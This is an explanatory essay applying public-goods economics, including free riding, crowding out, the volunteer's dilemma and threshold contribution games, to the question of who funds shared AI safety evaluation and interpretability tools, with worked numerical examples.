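# Who pays for shared AI safety tools: one large funder or many small contributors

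## Shared evaluation and interpretability tools as public goods

Organisations that study the safety of AI models share tools such as programs for running tests, collections of test questions, instruments for looking inside a model, and computing services that keep large models running for outside researchers. AI companies, government institutes, universities and small non-profits all use these tools, and most never pay for them. Economists call such goods public goods. They have modelled when one large funder will pay for a public good, when many small contributors will manage to pay for it together, and why it can go unfunded even though everyone concerned would be better off with it.

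### What the tools do

An evaluation is a test that measures what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Cybench, for instance, is a set of hacking exercises. The model receives a description of a target computer system and issues commands, which a program runs inside a sealed-off environment. The program returns the output, and the model continues until it finds a hidden string of text or runs out of attempts. Much of the work goes into the software around the exercises, including the sealed environment, the command loop, the scoring and the logs.

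An evaluation framework supplies that machinery once for everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute built one such framework, Inspect. The UK government's announcement, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), lists start-ups, academics, AI developers and governments among Inspect's intended users. Without common software, organisations rewrite the same tests. Allaire, in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, a post for the institute, describes benchmark code scattered across organisations, with duplicated work and little peer review. Tests like Cybench used to take a long time to set up, but a tester with the framework can now run one with a single command.

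Interpretability tools help researchers study what happens inside a model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to produce an answer. NNsight, a code package for models with published weights, lets researchers read and alter the activations partway through this process. A researcher who suspects that a model represents whether a sentence is true could record the activations for a thousand true sentences and a thousand false ones and look for a pattern that separates them. The researcher could then overwrite the pattern and see whether the model's answers change.

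*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) defines "AI safety infrastructure", citing the NNsight paper, as any system or process outside an AI system that helps people do safety research. This includes organisational processes and general-purpose computing clusters. The funding question concerns shared infrastructure in a narrower sense, meaning the software, test sets, trained research artefacts and hosted services that many organisations use to evaluate or interpret AI models.

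### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if somebody can keep others from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry illustrates rivalry with a grain of rice, which only one person can eat, and a symphony, which any number can enjoy. It uses a streetlight as an example of a good that is not excludable, since whoever pays for one cannot stop the neighbours from seeing by it. A public good is neither rival nor excludable, while a private good, such as food, is both. Club goods are excludable but not rival (a film in a half-empty cinema), and common-pool resources are rival but not excludable (fish in the sea).

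These labels can change. Radio broadcasts were once open to anyone with a receiver, but digital technology now lets broadcasters exclude listeners. With software, the label often depends on what the owner decides, since the owner could sell access to a testing framework by subscription. An owner who releases the framework under an open-source licence gives up that power, and has no practical way to recall the copies once they are on thousands of machines. So a funder who makes open release a condition of a grant turns a possible club good into a public good.

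Shared infrastructure comes in five kinds, and they do not all land in the same box.

| Kind | Example | Does one user leave less for others? | Can the owner keep users out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software frameworks | Inspect | No | Not after an open-source release |
| Collections of public tests | Inspect Evals | Copying takes nothing from others | Not after publication |
| Secret test questions | An exam that its owner never publishes | Partly, since each use may expose the questions | Yes |
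| Trained artefacts | Sparse autoencoders | No | Not after publication |
| Hosted services | Large models running on shared machines | Yes, once the machines are full | Yes |

Evaluation frameworks are the clearest example of a public good. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes used Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot in a pilot testing exercise. Bucknall and colleagues point out that two of the network's members had built these platforms without international cooperation. Public test collections are similar, but published questions can end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores.

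Secret test questions are closer to a club good, because their owner decides whose models to test. Two developers can be tested on the same questions without using them up, but a test that runs on a developer's own servers reveals the questions to that developer. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure testing environments that keep the questions private, which would make their use less rival. If the owner publishes the scores, anyone can read them, so a club good (the questions) yields a public good (knowledge of how the models did).

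A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger model. It breaks those activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment, and people can often label a feature, for example as "legal language". Training one can take a lot of computing power, but the resulting file costs almost nothing to copy. Someone who cannot run the larger model has little use for the file. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this point about published model weights, which they call inert without the computing power to run them. They borrow the term "impure public good" for something that is free to copy but needs a private purchase before it becomes useful, and the term fits sparse autoencoders for large models well.

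The main expense of a hosted service is running it. A software library costs comparatively little to host, as Tan and colleagues note, while a service that runs large models needs graphics processors (GPUs) for as long as it operates. When the GPUs are busy, time given to one researcher is unavailable to others, and the operator can refuse anyone an account. A crowded service is therefore a private good in the economist's sense, even if a charity provides it for free, and the operator could charge for access. Frameworks, published tests and published artefacts can't be funded this way, so the standard theory of public goods applies most directly to them.

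### Free riding

To free ride is to use or rely on a good while leaving others to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Free Rider Problem* lists three conditions that encourage this: each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member's own contribution probably costs them more than they get back from it, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. A small laboratory deciding whether to help maintain a testing framework will often meet all three conditions. It can use the framework without contributing if others maintain it, and its own few thousand dollars would not be enough to keep the framework going if they don't.

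The free rider problem takes two forms. Sometimes a few members pay and the rest use the good for free, so it exists but is underfunded. Sometimes everyone waits for someone else to pay and nobody builds it, so the problem occurs even though nobody is free riding. Easy copying may make the problem worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding suggests that people take a good for free more readily when they think one more user burdens nobody, which is close to true of a download.

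In an example with numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on public goods, two laboratories would each gain 100 from a tool that costs 150. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If only one pays, it loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each laboratory therefore does better by not paying, since it gets 100 instead of 25 if the other pays, and 0 instead of −50 if the other doesn't. As a result, neither pays and neither gains anything.

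The example assumes that a laboratory left on its own will pay the whole 150 for something worth 100 to it. Suppose instead that each laboratory can contribute either 75 or nothing, and that the tool is built only if both contribute. A laboratory that expects the other to pay would then lose its gain of 25 by holding back, because the tool would not be built. In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) studied games with this structure, in which each person contributes a fixed amount or nothing and the good is provided only if enough people contribute. McBride (2003) credits them with the first such model. The minimum changes the incentives a great deal, and shared software usually has one, because a half-built evaluation framework cannot run tests.

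Experiments also suggest that people free ride less than pure self-interest would predict. In a typical design, ten students receive €10 each and put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everyone gives everything, each student leaves with €20, but a student who gives nothing while the other nine give everything leaves with €28. Purely selfish players would therefore give nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey of this work, real groups usually contribute between 40% and 60% of the total that would be best for the group, and less as the game repeats. Experiments on students are weak evidence about how institutes spend their budgets, but a prediction that nobody ever contributes would be too strong.

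### Contributors, valuations and the threshold

Let *N* be the number of potential contributors to a tool, where a contributor is anyone who gives money, paid staff time or volunteer labour. Each has a valuation *v*, the most it would contribute for the tool to exist. The threshold *F* is the minimum total contribution needed to produce a usable tool. Because all *N* can use the same copy, the tool is worth building for the group as a whole if the sum of their valuations exceeds *F*. With a private good, each buyer's valuation must instead cover the cost of that buyer's own unit.

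An evaluation framework with a threshold *F* of $2 million can fall into one of three cases. The largest single valuation may reach *F*, only the sum of the valuations may reach it, or even the sum may fall short.

| Case | Potential contributors | Largest *v* | Sum of all *v* | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Single funder | One institute at $3 million, twenty groups at $150,000 each | $3 million | $6 million | Largest *v* is at least *F* |
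| 2. Pooling | Forty groups at $100,000 each | $100,000 | $4 million | Largest *v* is below *F*, but the sum is at least *F* |
| 3. Shortfall | Ten groups at $100,000 each | $100,000 | $1 million | The sum is below *F* |

In the single-funder case, the institute can pay the whole $2 million and still be $1 million better off. The twenty groups then receive a combined benefit of $3 million for free. If the institute closed, the groups' combined valuation would still exceed the $2 million threshold, but they would have to pool contributions of $100,000 each.

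In the pooling case, each of the forty groups pays an equal share of $50,000, half of what the framework is worth to it. A group that paid alone would spend $2 million on something worth $100,000 to it. Every group would rather pay its share than go without the framework, but someone has to collect the contributions.

Free riding doesn't cause the funding gap in the shortfall case, although the case looks similar from the outside. Even if all ten groups paid the full amount the framework was worth to them, they would still be $1 million short, so a better way of collecting money from the same groups wouldn't help.

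A philanthropic foundation fits the notation even if it may never run an evaluation. Its *v* is whatever it would pay for the tool to exist because the tool benefits other people. Economic models often assume that people value a public good only for what it does for them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on public goods gives charitable donations as an obvious counterexample. A foundation can also free ride. If it cares only that the framework exists and expects a government to pay for it, it can keep its $2 million for something else. A donor who also values the act of giving has less reason to wait for someone else to pay.

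The sum measures how much money potential contributors, including foundations, would be willing to give, which may differ from the tool's total benefit because people who never contribute may benefit too. Economists call such side benefits positive externalities, and safety testing plausibly has large ones, since the public gains if a developer finds a dangerous fault before release. Suppose the ten groups' framework would also bring outsiders benefits worth $1.5 million. Total benefits would then be $2.5 million against a cost of $2 million, so the framework would be worth building, although the ten groups could never pay for it themselves. A foundation willing to give $1.2 million on the outsiders' behalf would raise the sum to $2.2 million and turn the shortfall into a pooling problem. A foundation willing to give $2 million or more could fund the framework alone.

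In practice, nobody can look up how much a tool is worth to each group. Groups that hope others will pay have a reason to understate its value to them, so a group that would give $100,000 and a group that would give $10,000 may tell a fundraiser the same thing. The absence of a tool is therefore poor evidence of whether forty groups are waiting for one another to pay or ten groups could never have afforded it together.

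## When one funder pays for everything

A shared tool can get built without anyone organising its users if one of them wants it enough. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, called a group "privileged" if at least one member would rather pay the whole cost of a shared good than go without it. The institute and the twenty groups in the single-funder case form a privileged group because the institute values the framework at $3 million and it costs $2 million. If it cost $3.5 million, the group would not be privileged, because no single member would pay the whole cost, even though the members together value the framework at $6 million.

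Olson added that in such groups the smaller members exploit the larger ones. Olson (2008) explains in the encyclopedia entry *collective action* that the member with the highest demand buys as much of the good as it wants for itself, and everyone else automatically receives the same amount. If that is more than the others would have bought, they have no reason to add anything. In the example, the institute receives half of the total benefit and pays the entire cost.

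"Exploit" is a strong word for this, since the institute still does better than it would without the framework. But the institute has little power to change how the cost is split. If it threatened to withdraw unless the groups contributed, they would have good reason to doubt the threat, because the institute would lose its own $1 million gain. Olson expects a less extreme imbalance where the large member also gets private benefits from paying or where members' wealth affects their demand. He still sees the imbalance in military alliances, cartels and metropolitan areas whose municipalities differ greatly in size.

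### Goods that improve with every extra dollar

A framework that already runs can still use more money. Its maintainers could support more models, fix bugs faster or write better documentation. When every extra dollar improves the tool a little, the threshold no longer matters, and each funder has to decide how much to give.

The same reasoning covers some tools that have a funding threshold. Developers rarely know exactly what a project will cost, so each extra dollar raises the probability that the money will be enough. Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, credit Nitzan and Romano with noticing that such a project behaves much like a good whose quantity rises smoothly with total contributions.

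The standard model of such goods comes from Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*. A simple version of it needs only a few symbols. Let *G* be the total that all funders give to the tool. A funder with wealth *w* gives *g* and keeps *w* − *g* for everything else, which for a foundation would mean its other grants. Its utility, a number that is higher for outcomes it likes better, is

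U = (1 − a)·ln(w − g) + a·ln(G)

The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the funder cares about the tool compared with everything else. The logarithms mean that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, both for the tool and for other spending.

Each funder takes the others' gifts as given and asks whether to move one more dollar to the tool. Doing so raises the second term by *a*/*G* and lowers the first by (1 − *a*)/(*w* − *g*). A funder that gives anything stops where these are equal, which happens when

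w − g = ((1 − a)/a)·G

A funder contributes only if its total wealth, *w*, is greater than ((1 − *a*)/*a*)·*G*. Below that level, even its first dollar does more good elsewhere, so it gives nothing. The more money a tool already has, the richer a funder must be to add any.

If *a* = 0.1, the cutoff is nine times *G*. With total wealth of 1,000, a single owner gives 100 and keeps 900. If ten owners split the same wealth equally, each keeps 9*G*, so together they keep 90*G* and give away *G*. These amounts add up to the total wealth, so 91*G* = 1,000 and *G* is about 11. Each owner gives about 1.1.

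| How the 1,000 is divided | Who gives | Total for the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One owner with 1,000 | The owner | 100 |
| One with 600, one with 400 | Only the richer one | 60 |
| One with 550, nine with 50 each | Only the richest | 55 |
| Two with 500 each | Both | 53 |
| Ten with 100 each | All ten | 11 |

The ten equal owners care about the tool as much as the single owner does, yet the tool receives about a ninth as much money. All ten would be better off, by their own measure, if each gave 10 and the tool received 100. But that is not an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no contributor gains by changing only its own. If nine owners gave 10 each, or 90 in total, the tenth owner's cutoff would be nine times 90, or 810. Its wealth is only 100, so it would give nothing.

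The row with one large owner and nine small ones shows a stronger form of Olson's claim. The large owner gives 55, which puts the cutoff for contributing at 495. The small owners have only 50 each, so they contribute nothing, even though they share the large owner's preferences. The assumption of shared preferences matters a lot, because a small laboratory that runs a framework every day may care about it far more than a foundation with forty other programmes does. But the difference would have to be very large to change the result. A laboratory with wealth of 50 would start to give only if its weight *a* exceeded about 0.52, which would mean caring more about the tool than about all its other spending combined.

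### Neutrality and crowding out

When two owners have 500 each, each keeps about 473.7 and gives 26.3. If 20 moves from one to the other, leaving them with 520 and 480, the richer gives 46.3 and the poorer gives 6.3. Their combined gift is still 52.6, and each still keeps 473.7 for other things.

Economists call this the neutrality result. Warr proved it in 1983, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended it well beyond the logarithmic example. Transferring wealth among contributors doesn't change total provision, as long as the set of contributors stays the same. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) add, in a review of later work titled *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, that contributors with the same preferences end up with the same private spending and utility. If one is wealthier than another, the entire difference goes to the shared good. That is why, in the example, an owner with 8% more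 wealth gives about seven times as much.

The result does not hold for larger transfers. If the two owners have 600 and 400, the poorer one falls below the cutoff and stops giving, while the richer one gives 60. Concentrating wealth therefore increases the tool's funding.

Faias and colleagues also describe a case, from Cornes and Sandler, in which non-contributors can gain by giving money to a contributor. For example, a foundation might have 550 and a thousand small groups 50 each. Only the foundation funds the tool, giving a tenth of its wealth, or 55. If every group gave the foundation 1, its wealth would rise to 1,550 and it would give the tool 155. Every group would be better off, even though the foundation would spend nine-tenths of the new money elsewhere. No group would do this alone, since its 1 would add only 0.1 to the tool's funding.

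Under neutrality, an attempt to help a tool that already has funders can leave its total funding unchanged. Suppose a government taxes the two owners with 500 by 10 each and gives the 20 to the tool. Each owner cuts its own gift by 10, so the tool still gets 52.6. Economists call this crowding out, the fall in some contributors' giving that follows a rise in another's. *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni, 1993) describes the shared good as a conduit through which people can undo a tax. A donor who loses a dollar to the government's contribution can recover it by giving a dollar less. Crowding out can even occur between two donors who support different goods, so long as a third donor supports both.

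In this model, even money from outside the funders' own budgets adds little to the tool's funding. If a newcomer gives 20 when there are two equal owners, the owners cut their combined gift by about 19, and the tool gains about 1. If there is instead a single owner of 1,000 who was giving 100, that owner cuts its gift to 82, and the tool gains 2. So a newcomer who supports a tool with a dominant funder mostly frees that funder's money for other purposes, which the newcomer may not like.

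These calculations assume that each funder knows what the others have. Barbieri and Malueg studied donors who know their own wealth but not anyone else's. If the government funds a grant by taxing only donors who never give, or who give only when they turn out to be rich, total provision rises, but by less than the grant. If it taxes donors who always give, the grant crowds out private giving completely. Barbieri and Malueg also constructed an example with a proportional income tax in which private giving falls by more than the government adds.

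### Why small donors give anyway

One objection is that small donors do give to things with large funders. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that, in the model, the fraction of people who contribute shrinks towards zero as the economy grows, so in a large country only the very rich would support public radio or the Red Cross. *Differentiated Public Goods* (Chung, 2024) repeats the evidence that Andreoni set against this prediction. More than 85% of American households gave to charity. In 1971 the average household gave over $200, and even households in the lowest quarter of incomes averaged $70, against $350 in the highest. Studies of government spending on charitable activities found that an extra dollar reduced private giving by only 5 to 28 cents.

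Bernheim (1986) had already found that the model has "untenable implications" when it assumes that people care about their own gifts only for what those gifts add to the total. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, changed that assumption. His donors care about the total but also get some satisfaction, a "warm glow", from giving. Someone else's dollar is then an imperfect substitute for their own, so neutrality fails and crowding out is only partial.

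A small warm glow goes a long way. Return to the ten owners with 100 each, and give each owner's own gift a weight of 0.02 in its utility:

U = 0.88·ln(w − g) + 0.10·ln(G) + 0.02·ln(g)

Each owner now gives about 3.3 instead of 1.1, so the tool receives 33 instead of 11. If an outsider adds 10, the owners cut their combined gift by about 2.6. Crowding out falls from 99% in the original version to 26%. The 0.02 is an invented number, and the theory can fit a wide range of giving with a suitable weight, which is a weakness as well as a strength. Institutions may also get less warm glow from giving than households do. For a foundation, the closest equivalents are probably public credit and a say in what the developers build next.

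Chung offers another explanation, which doesn't assume that people enjoy giving. The older models treat all charity as a single good, whereas real donors favour different causes. In Chung's example, two people care about the same two goods, but each values a different one more. Each person pays only for their own favourite and can't rely on the other to fund it, and both goods reach the level that is best for the pair.

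Chung acknowledges choosing the assumptions to produce this extreme result. If several donors share a favourite, they still free ride on one another. The idea still seems relevant to AI safety tools, because a funder who mainly wants better interpretability software can't count on one who mainly wants hacking tests to pay for it. In Chung's model, a government grant can even increase private giving. But specialisation may leave each tool dependent on the one funder who favours it.

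### Measured crowding out

Household surveys can't easily separate warm glow from other possible reasons for incomplete crowding out, such as donors not knowing what the government gives. Andreoni therefore tested the prediction in a laboratory, where he could control what people knew and what they earned.

He put students into groups of three and gave each student seven tokens. They decided at the same time how many to invest in a common fund, using a table that showed their earnings for every combination of choices. In equilibrium, each student would invest three tokens and earn 61 cents. If all three invested six, each would earn $1.09. Most earlier experiments had used games in which a selfish player invests nothing. He couldn't use those because there would have been no voluntary giving for a tax to crowd out.

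A second set of students faced a tax: the experimenter automatically put two of each student's tokens into the fund, and the students chose how many more to add. The equilibrium investment was still three tokens each, including the tax, so with complete crowding out the taxed students would add one. In all, 108 students took part, each playing 20 rounds and changing partners every four rounds.

Counting the tax, the taxed students invested 0.57 tokens more on average, so they had offset 71.5% of the two-token tax. In the last round with each set of partners, when they had no further chance to influence them, the figure rose to 84%. Andreoni took the part they did not offset as evidence that people get some private benefit from giving. He also noted that the averages might understate crowding out, because taxed students who wanted to invest fewer than two tokens in total could not.

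Later experiments came closer to the pure model. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004) repeated Andreoni's conditions in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation* and found almost complete crowding out. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* reports an experiment that mixed the groups after every round and used two sizes of tax. The data were consistent with complete crowding out in two of three comparisons, but not in the one most like Andreoni's.

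Some of the leftover generosity may be confusion, since confused players also depart from the equilibrium. In a separate experiment, reported in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni found that, on average, about half of all cooperation came from people who understood that they could free ride and chose to cooperate anyway.

The laboratory estimates run from about 70% to nearly 100%, while the field estimates that Andreoni cites are far lower, including 28% from Abrams and Schmitz and 5% from Clotfelter, both using aggregate data, and 13% from Kingma's study of public radio. Which range applies to a funder of AI safety tools probably depends on how closely it watches other funders. A household that gives to a radio station may not know how large the station's government grant is, whereas a foundation that asks every applicant about its other income is much more like a student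 reading the payoff table. The laboratory range therefore seems the better guess for large institutional funders, though students playing for about $13 each are thin evidence for it.

### Several funders who could each pay alone

A privileged group can have more than one member willing to pay the tool's full cost. Each of them can then wait for another to pay, so having several willing funders may not make the tool's position stronger.

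Suppose *n* funders each value a tool at *v*, and any one of them could pay the tool's full cost *c*, which is less than *v*. They decide at the same time, without talking. If two or more pay, the extra money is wasted. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

There are *n* equilibria in which one funder pays and the others do nothing, one for each funder. If a dominant funder has a long record of paying, the equilibrium in which it pays might be the obvious choice. When the funders are interchangeable, nothing singles out a payer, so the natural equilibrium to study is one in which each funder declines to pay with the same probability *q*.

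For a funder to be willing to leave its choice to chance, paying and holding back must be equally good. Paying gives it *v* − *c* for certain. Holding back gives it *v* if at least one of the other *n* − 1 funders pays, which happens with probability 1 − *q*^(*n* − 1). Setting the two equal gives

v − c = v·(1 − q^(n − 1))

and therefore q^(n − 1) = c/v, or q = (c/v)^(1/(n − 1)). The tool goes unfunded when all *n* hold back, which has probability

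q^n = (c/v)^(n/(n − 1))

With a cost of $2 million and valuations of $4 million, *c*/*v* is 0.5.

| Number of funders | Chance that a given funder pays | Chance that nobody pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |

With two funders, there is a 25% chance that neither pays and they get no tool, and a 25% chance that both pay for the same tool. As the number of funders grows, the chance that nobody pays approaches 50%.

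The institute that values the framework at $3 million will certainly pay the $2 million if it knows it is the only possible funder. If there is a second institute just like it, each declines to pay with probability *c*/*v*, or two-thirds, so there is a 44% chance that neither pays. On average, each institute still gains only *v* − *c*, or $1 million, the same as if it paid alone, because the chance of getting the framework for free is offset by the risk of not getting it at all.

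Diekmann's 1985 work on the volunteer's dilemma predicts that as a group grows, each player becomes less likely to contribute and the whole group becomes less likely to get the good. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025), a paper mainly about how voters check facts, reports that experiments support the first prediction but typically fail to find the second, citing Goeree and colleagues (2017) and Campos-Mercade (2021).

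A small departure from the equilibrium is enough to produce this pattern. In equilibrium, each of ten funders pays with a probability of about 7%. If some extra willingness to help raises that to 15%, the chance that nobody pays falls from 46% to 20%, which is lower than the 25% for two funders. Each funder is still far less likely to pay than a funder in a pair, which fits the first prediction.

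Ginzburg suggests a different mechanism. In the standard game, a player who decides to contribute always succeeds, but real players may forget or make mistakes, and avoiding mistakes takes effort. If the chance of success rises gradually with effort, adding players can make the good more or less likely to be provided, depending on how quickly extra effort raises that chance.

The experiments therefore give little evidence that a tool's funding prospects are worse with ten capable funders than with two. They better support a weaker warning, that a developer shouldn't expect any particular funder to be as willing to pay when there are several. The game also leaves out the simplest remedy, that funders can talk to each other and split the cost.

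### Waiting for another funder to give in

Funders can also wait, an option that the volunteer's dilemma leaves out. A foundation that declines to pay for a tool in March can still pay for it in September. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984) modelled this as a waiting game, in which any member of a group can pay for a shared good at any time and each hopes that another will do so first.

In their model, each member knows its own cost of providing the good but not the others' costs. The member with the lowest cost gives in and pays first, because it would save the least if someone else paid and has the largest net gain to lose from delay. By the same reasoning, if funders face equal costs but value a tool differently, the one that values it most tends to give in first. Olson's large member still pays for everyone, but only after a delay. Funders also have another reason to understate how much they value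 a tool, because others will wait for a funder they believe to be eager.

A version with two identical funders shows how much they can lose by waiting. Each values a tool at $4 million and could pay its $2 million cost alone. While they wait, the opportunity may disappear, perhaps because the developers take other jobs. If this happens at a steady rate of 0.5 a year, they have a 39% chance of losing the project if they wait a year.

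At every moment, a funder weighs the risk of losing the project against the chance that the other funder will pay. Losing the project would cost it $2 million, the difference between its valuation and the price, and it would save $2 million if the other paid. Because these amounts are equal, a funder is content to keep waiting only if the other pays at the same rate as the opportunity disappears, 0.5 a year. With both funders paying at that rate, the combined rate is 1 a year. The average wait is therefore one year if the opportunity lasts, and the chance that someone pays before it disappears is 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 67%.

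With ten such funders, each is indifferent between paying and waiting only if the other nine together give in at a rate of 0.5 a year. Each therefore gives in at a rate of about 0.056 a year, and all ten together at about 0.56. The average wait rises to 1.8 years, and the chance that the tool gets built falls to 53%.

That increase in the wait depends on the funders being identical. If their costs differ and are private, as Bliss and Nalebuff assumed, a larger group gives each member more people to wait for, but it is also more likely to include someone who can provide the tool cheaply, which could shorten the wait. With identical funders, a larger group never shortens the wait. Each funder's expected gain is $2 million whether there are two funders or ten, the same as it could have had by paying on the first day.

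## When no funder will pay the minimum cost alone

In the pooling case, forty groups each value an evaluation framework at $100,000, and the framework costs $2 million. No group would pay for all of it, so none gains by waiting for another to do so. Suppose all forty make offers at the same time, without talking to each other, and the developers build the framework only if the offers total at least $2 million.

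Every group offering $50,000 is an equilibrium. A group that withdrew its offer would save $50,000 but lose a framework worth $100,000 to it, and a group that raised its offer would get nothing for the extra money. Each offer is a pivotal contribution, meaning that the total would miss the threshold without it. This removes the usual incentive to free ride, because if a group held back a dollar, every group would lose the whole framework, whereas holding back a dollar from a tool that improves smoothly with money makes the tool only slightly worse.

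Many unequal splits are equilibria too. Twenty-five groups could offer $80,000 each while the other fifteen offer nothing. The fifteen would be free riding, but each of the twenty-five would still rather pay $80,000 than lose the framework. *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?* (Alberti and Cartwright, 2010) gives the general condition that the offers must add up to exactly the threshold and each contributor must pay less than the good is worth to it.

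Unfortunately, it is also an equilibrium for every group to offer nothing, since no group would pay the whole $2 million alone.

The threshold therefore turns a free-rider problem into a coordination problem. Every group prefers any successful split to having no framework, but each wants to pay less and has to believe that the others will pay. If the developers keep the money when the total falls short, a group risks $50,000 to gain $50,000, so it should pay only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that all 39 others will. If each of the others pays independently with the same probability, that probability must be at least 98.2%. Even at 98.2%, the forty groups would reach the threshold only about half of the time.

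### What refunds change

Now suppose the developers return every offer if the total falls short. If the only choices are $50,000 and nothing, offering the money is never worse than offering nothing, because a group either gets the framework for half of what it is worth to them or gets its money back. The group no longer needs to be confident that the others will contribute.

Refunds work less well when groups can offer any amount. Suppose each offers $48,700. The total is $1,948,000, which is $52,000 short. To close the gap alone, a group would have to raise its offer to $100,700, which is more than the framework is worth to it. So no group raises its offer, and the framework goes unfunded because the total is less than 3% short. Without refunds, these offers could not be an equilibrium, since each group would rather keep its $48,700 than lose it on a failed project.

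Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, argued that such failures are not believable outcomes when contributors get refunds. They used a refinement, a test that discards equilibria resting on implausible choices. To pass, an equilibrium must survive a small chance that people make mistakes, and no contributor may make an offer that could only hurt them, such as offering more than the good is worth to them. With refunds, contributors fund a good worth more than it costs in every equilibrium that passes.

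The equilibrium in which all forty groups offer nothing shows how the test works. Suppose each group very occasionally makes a large offer by mistake, though never one as high as $100,000. If one group deliberately offers $99,000, twenty such mistakes by others are enough to fund the framework, but if that group offers nothing, it takes twenty-one. When mistakes are rare enough, twenty are so much more likely than twenty-one that the group does better by offering $99,000, because the refund makes the offer free whenever the project fails. The equilibrium therefore fails the test.

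The logic is sound, but a grant-maker following it would have to base its decision on the chance of twenty simultaneous mistakes. An organisation that thinks the project will almost certainly fail may not spend staff time on an application or a pledge. Some designs strengthen the incentive by paying contributors a bonus if the project fails, an idea that Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) traces to 1998.

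### Fixed contributions and larger groups

Palfrey and Rosenthal's game of fixed contributions is the volunteer's dilemma if one contribution is enough. If the good needs more than one, exactly the required number of players contribute in some equilibria, but it is unclear which players those will be.

*Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) studies groups whose members are identical, so each contributes with the same probability *p*. One of its examples needs six contributions, each costing 20% of what the good is worth to a member. In dollars, a tool might cost $120,000 and be worth $100,000 to each of *n* funders, which can contribute $20,000 or nothing, so no funder would pay the full cost alone.

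Without refunds, a contribution pays off only if exactly five of the other *n* − 1 groups contribute. A group is willing to leave its choice to chance when the probability of this equals the cost of contributing divided by the value of the tool:

C(n − 1, 5)·p^5·(1 − p)^(n − 6) = 0.2

Here C(*n* − 1, 5) is the number of ways to choose five groups from the others. The equation usually has two solutions, and Nöldeke and Peña use the one with the higher *p*, which is better for every member. With refunds, a contributor pays only if the tool succeeds, so the probability that exactly five others contribute must equal 0.2 times the probability that at least five do. Solving both equations for different values of *n* gives these chances of success.

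| Number of groups | Chance of success without refunds | Chance of success with refunds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 97% | 97% |
| 10 | 80% | 84% |
| 15 | 63% | 75% |
| 22 | 47% | 70% |
| 40 | 0% | 65% |

A larger pool has more potential contributors, but each is less likely to contribute because its money is less likely to be pivotal. Nöldeke and Peña proved that, without refunds, the second effect always outweighs the first in the best equilibrium of this kind. With more than 22 groups, no value of *p* makes a contribution pivotal 20% of the time, so no one contributes.

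If a contribution cost less than about 17.5% of the tool's value in this example, the chance of success would still fall as the group grew, but it would level off above zero instead of collapsing. Nöldeke and Peña proved that when contributions are that cheap, the chance of success also falls with refunds. They left open whether it does when contributions are more expensive. At 20%, the figures with refunds also fall, though much more slowly.

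The same reasoning applies to the original forty groups. If each contribution is fixed at $80,000, the framework needs 25 of them. One group's contribution is pivotal at most 13% of the time, however likely the groups are to contribute, but it would have to be pivotal 80% of the time to be worth making. Without refunds, the only equilibrium in which all groups behave alike is therefore one where nobody pays. With refunds, each group would pledge with a probability of about 25%, and the chance of getting 25 pledges would be about one in a million.

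These results require the groups to be identical, to know the threshold and the number of groups, and to have no way of sorting themselves into payers and non-payers. The tool must also need more than one contribution, and the number it needs must stay fixed as the number of groups grows. Nöldeke and Peña point out that groups that deal with each other repeatedly can take on different roles, and they see little hope of extending their proofs to groups with private costs or valuations.

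The biggest obstacle is the lack of roles, meaning a shared expectation of which groups will pay. If an organiser names 25 groups and everyone expects those 25 to pay, each is pivotal, however many other groups exist. A large contributor has a natural role because everyone can tell it apart from the rest. Small groups of similar size need someone to assign the roles, or a convention such as equal shares. Equal shares of $50,000 from all 40 groups would make every group pivotal, but a single refusal would stop the project.

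### When nobody knows the exact threshold

Developers often give a range of costs rather than a price, so contributors may not know whether their money will decide if the tool gets funded. McBride studied this uncertainty in the game with fixed contributions and no refunds, and found that it can raise or lower contributions, depending on how much the good is worth.

Suppose a tool needs about twenty contributions of $20,000 each. The groups might have a precise estimate of how many contributions are needed, or a vague one with the same average.

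| Contributions needed | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good estimate | 0% | 0% | 15% | 70% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Vague estimate | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

If the tool is worth $250,000 to each group, a contribution is worth making when it has at least an 8% chance of being pivotal. With the good estimate, 21 groups contribute, because the 21st contribution has a 15% chance of being pivotal and a 22nd would have none. With the vague estimate, 22 groups contribute, so greater uncertainty raises the total, but the chance of success falls from 100% to 95%.

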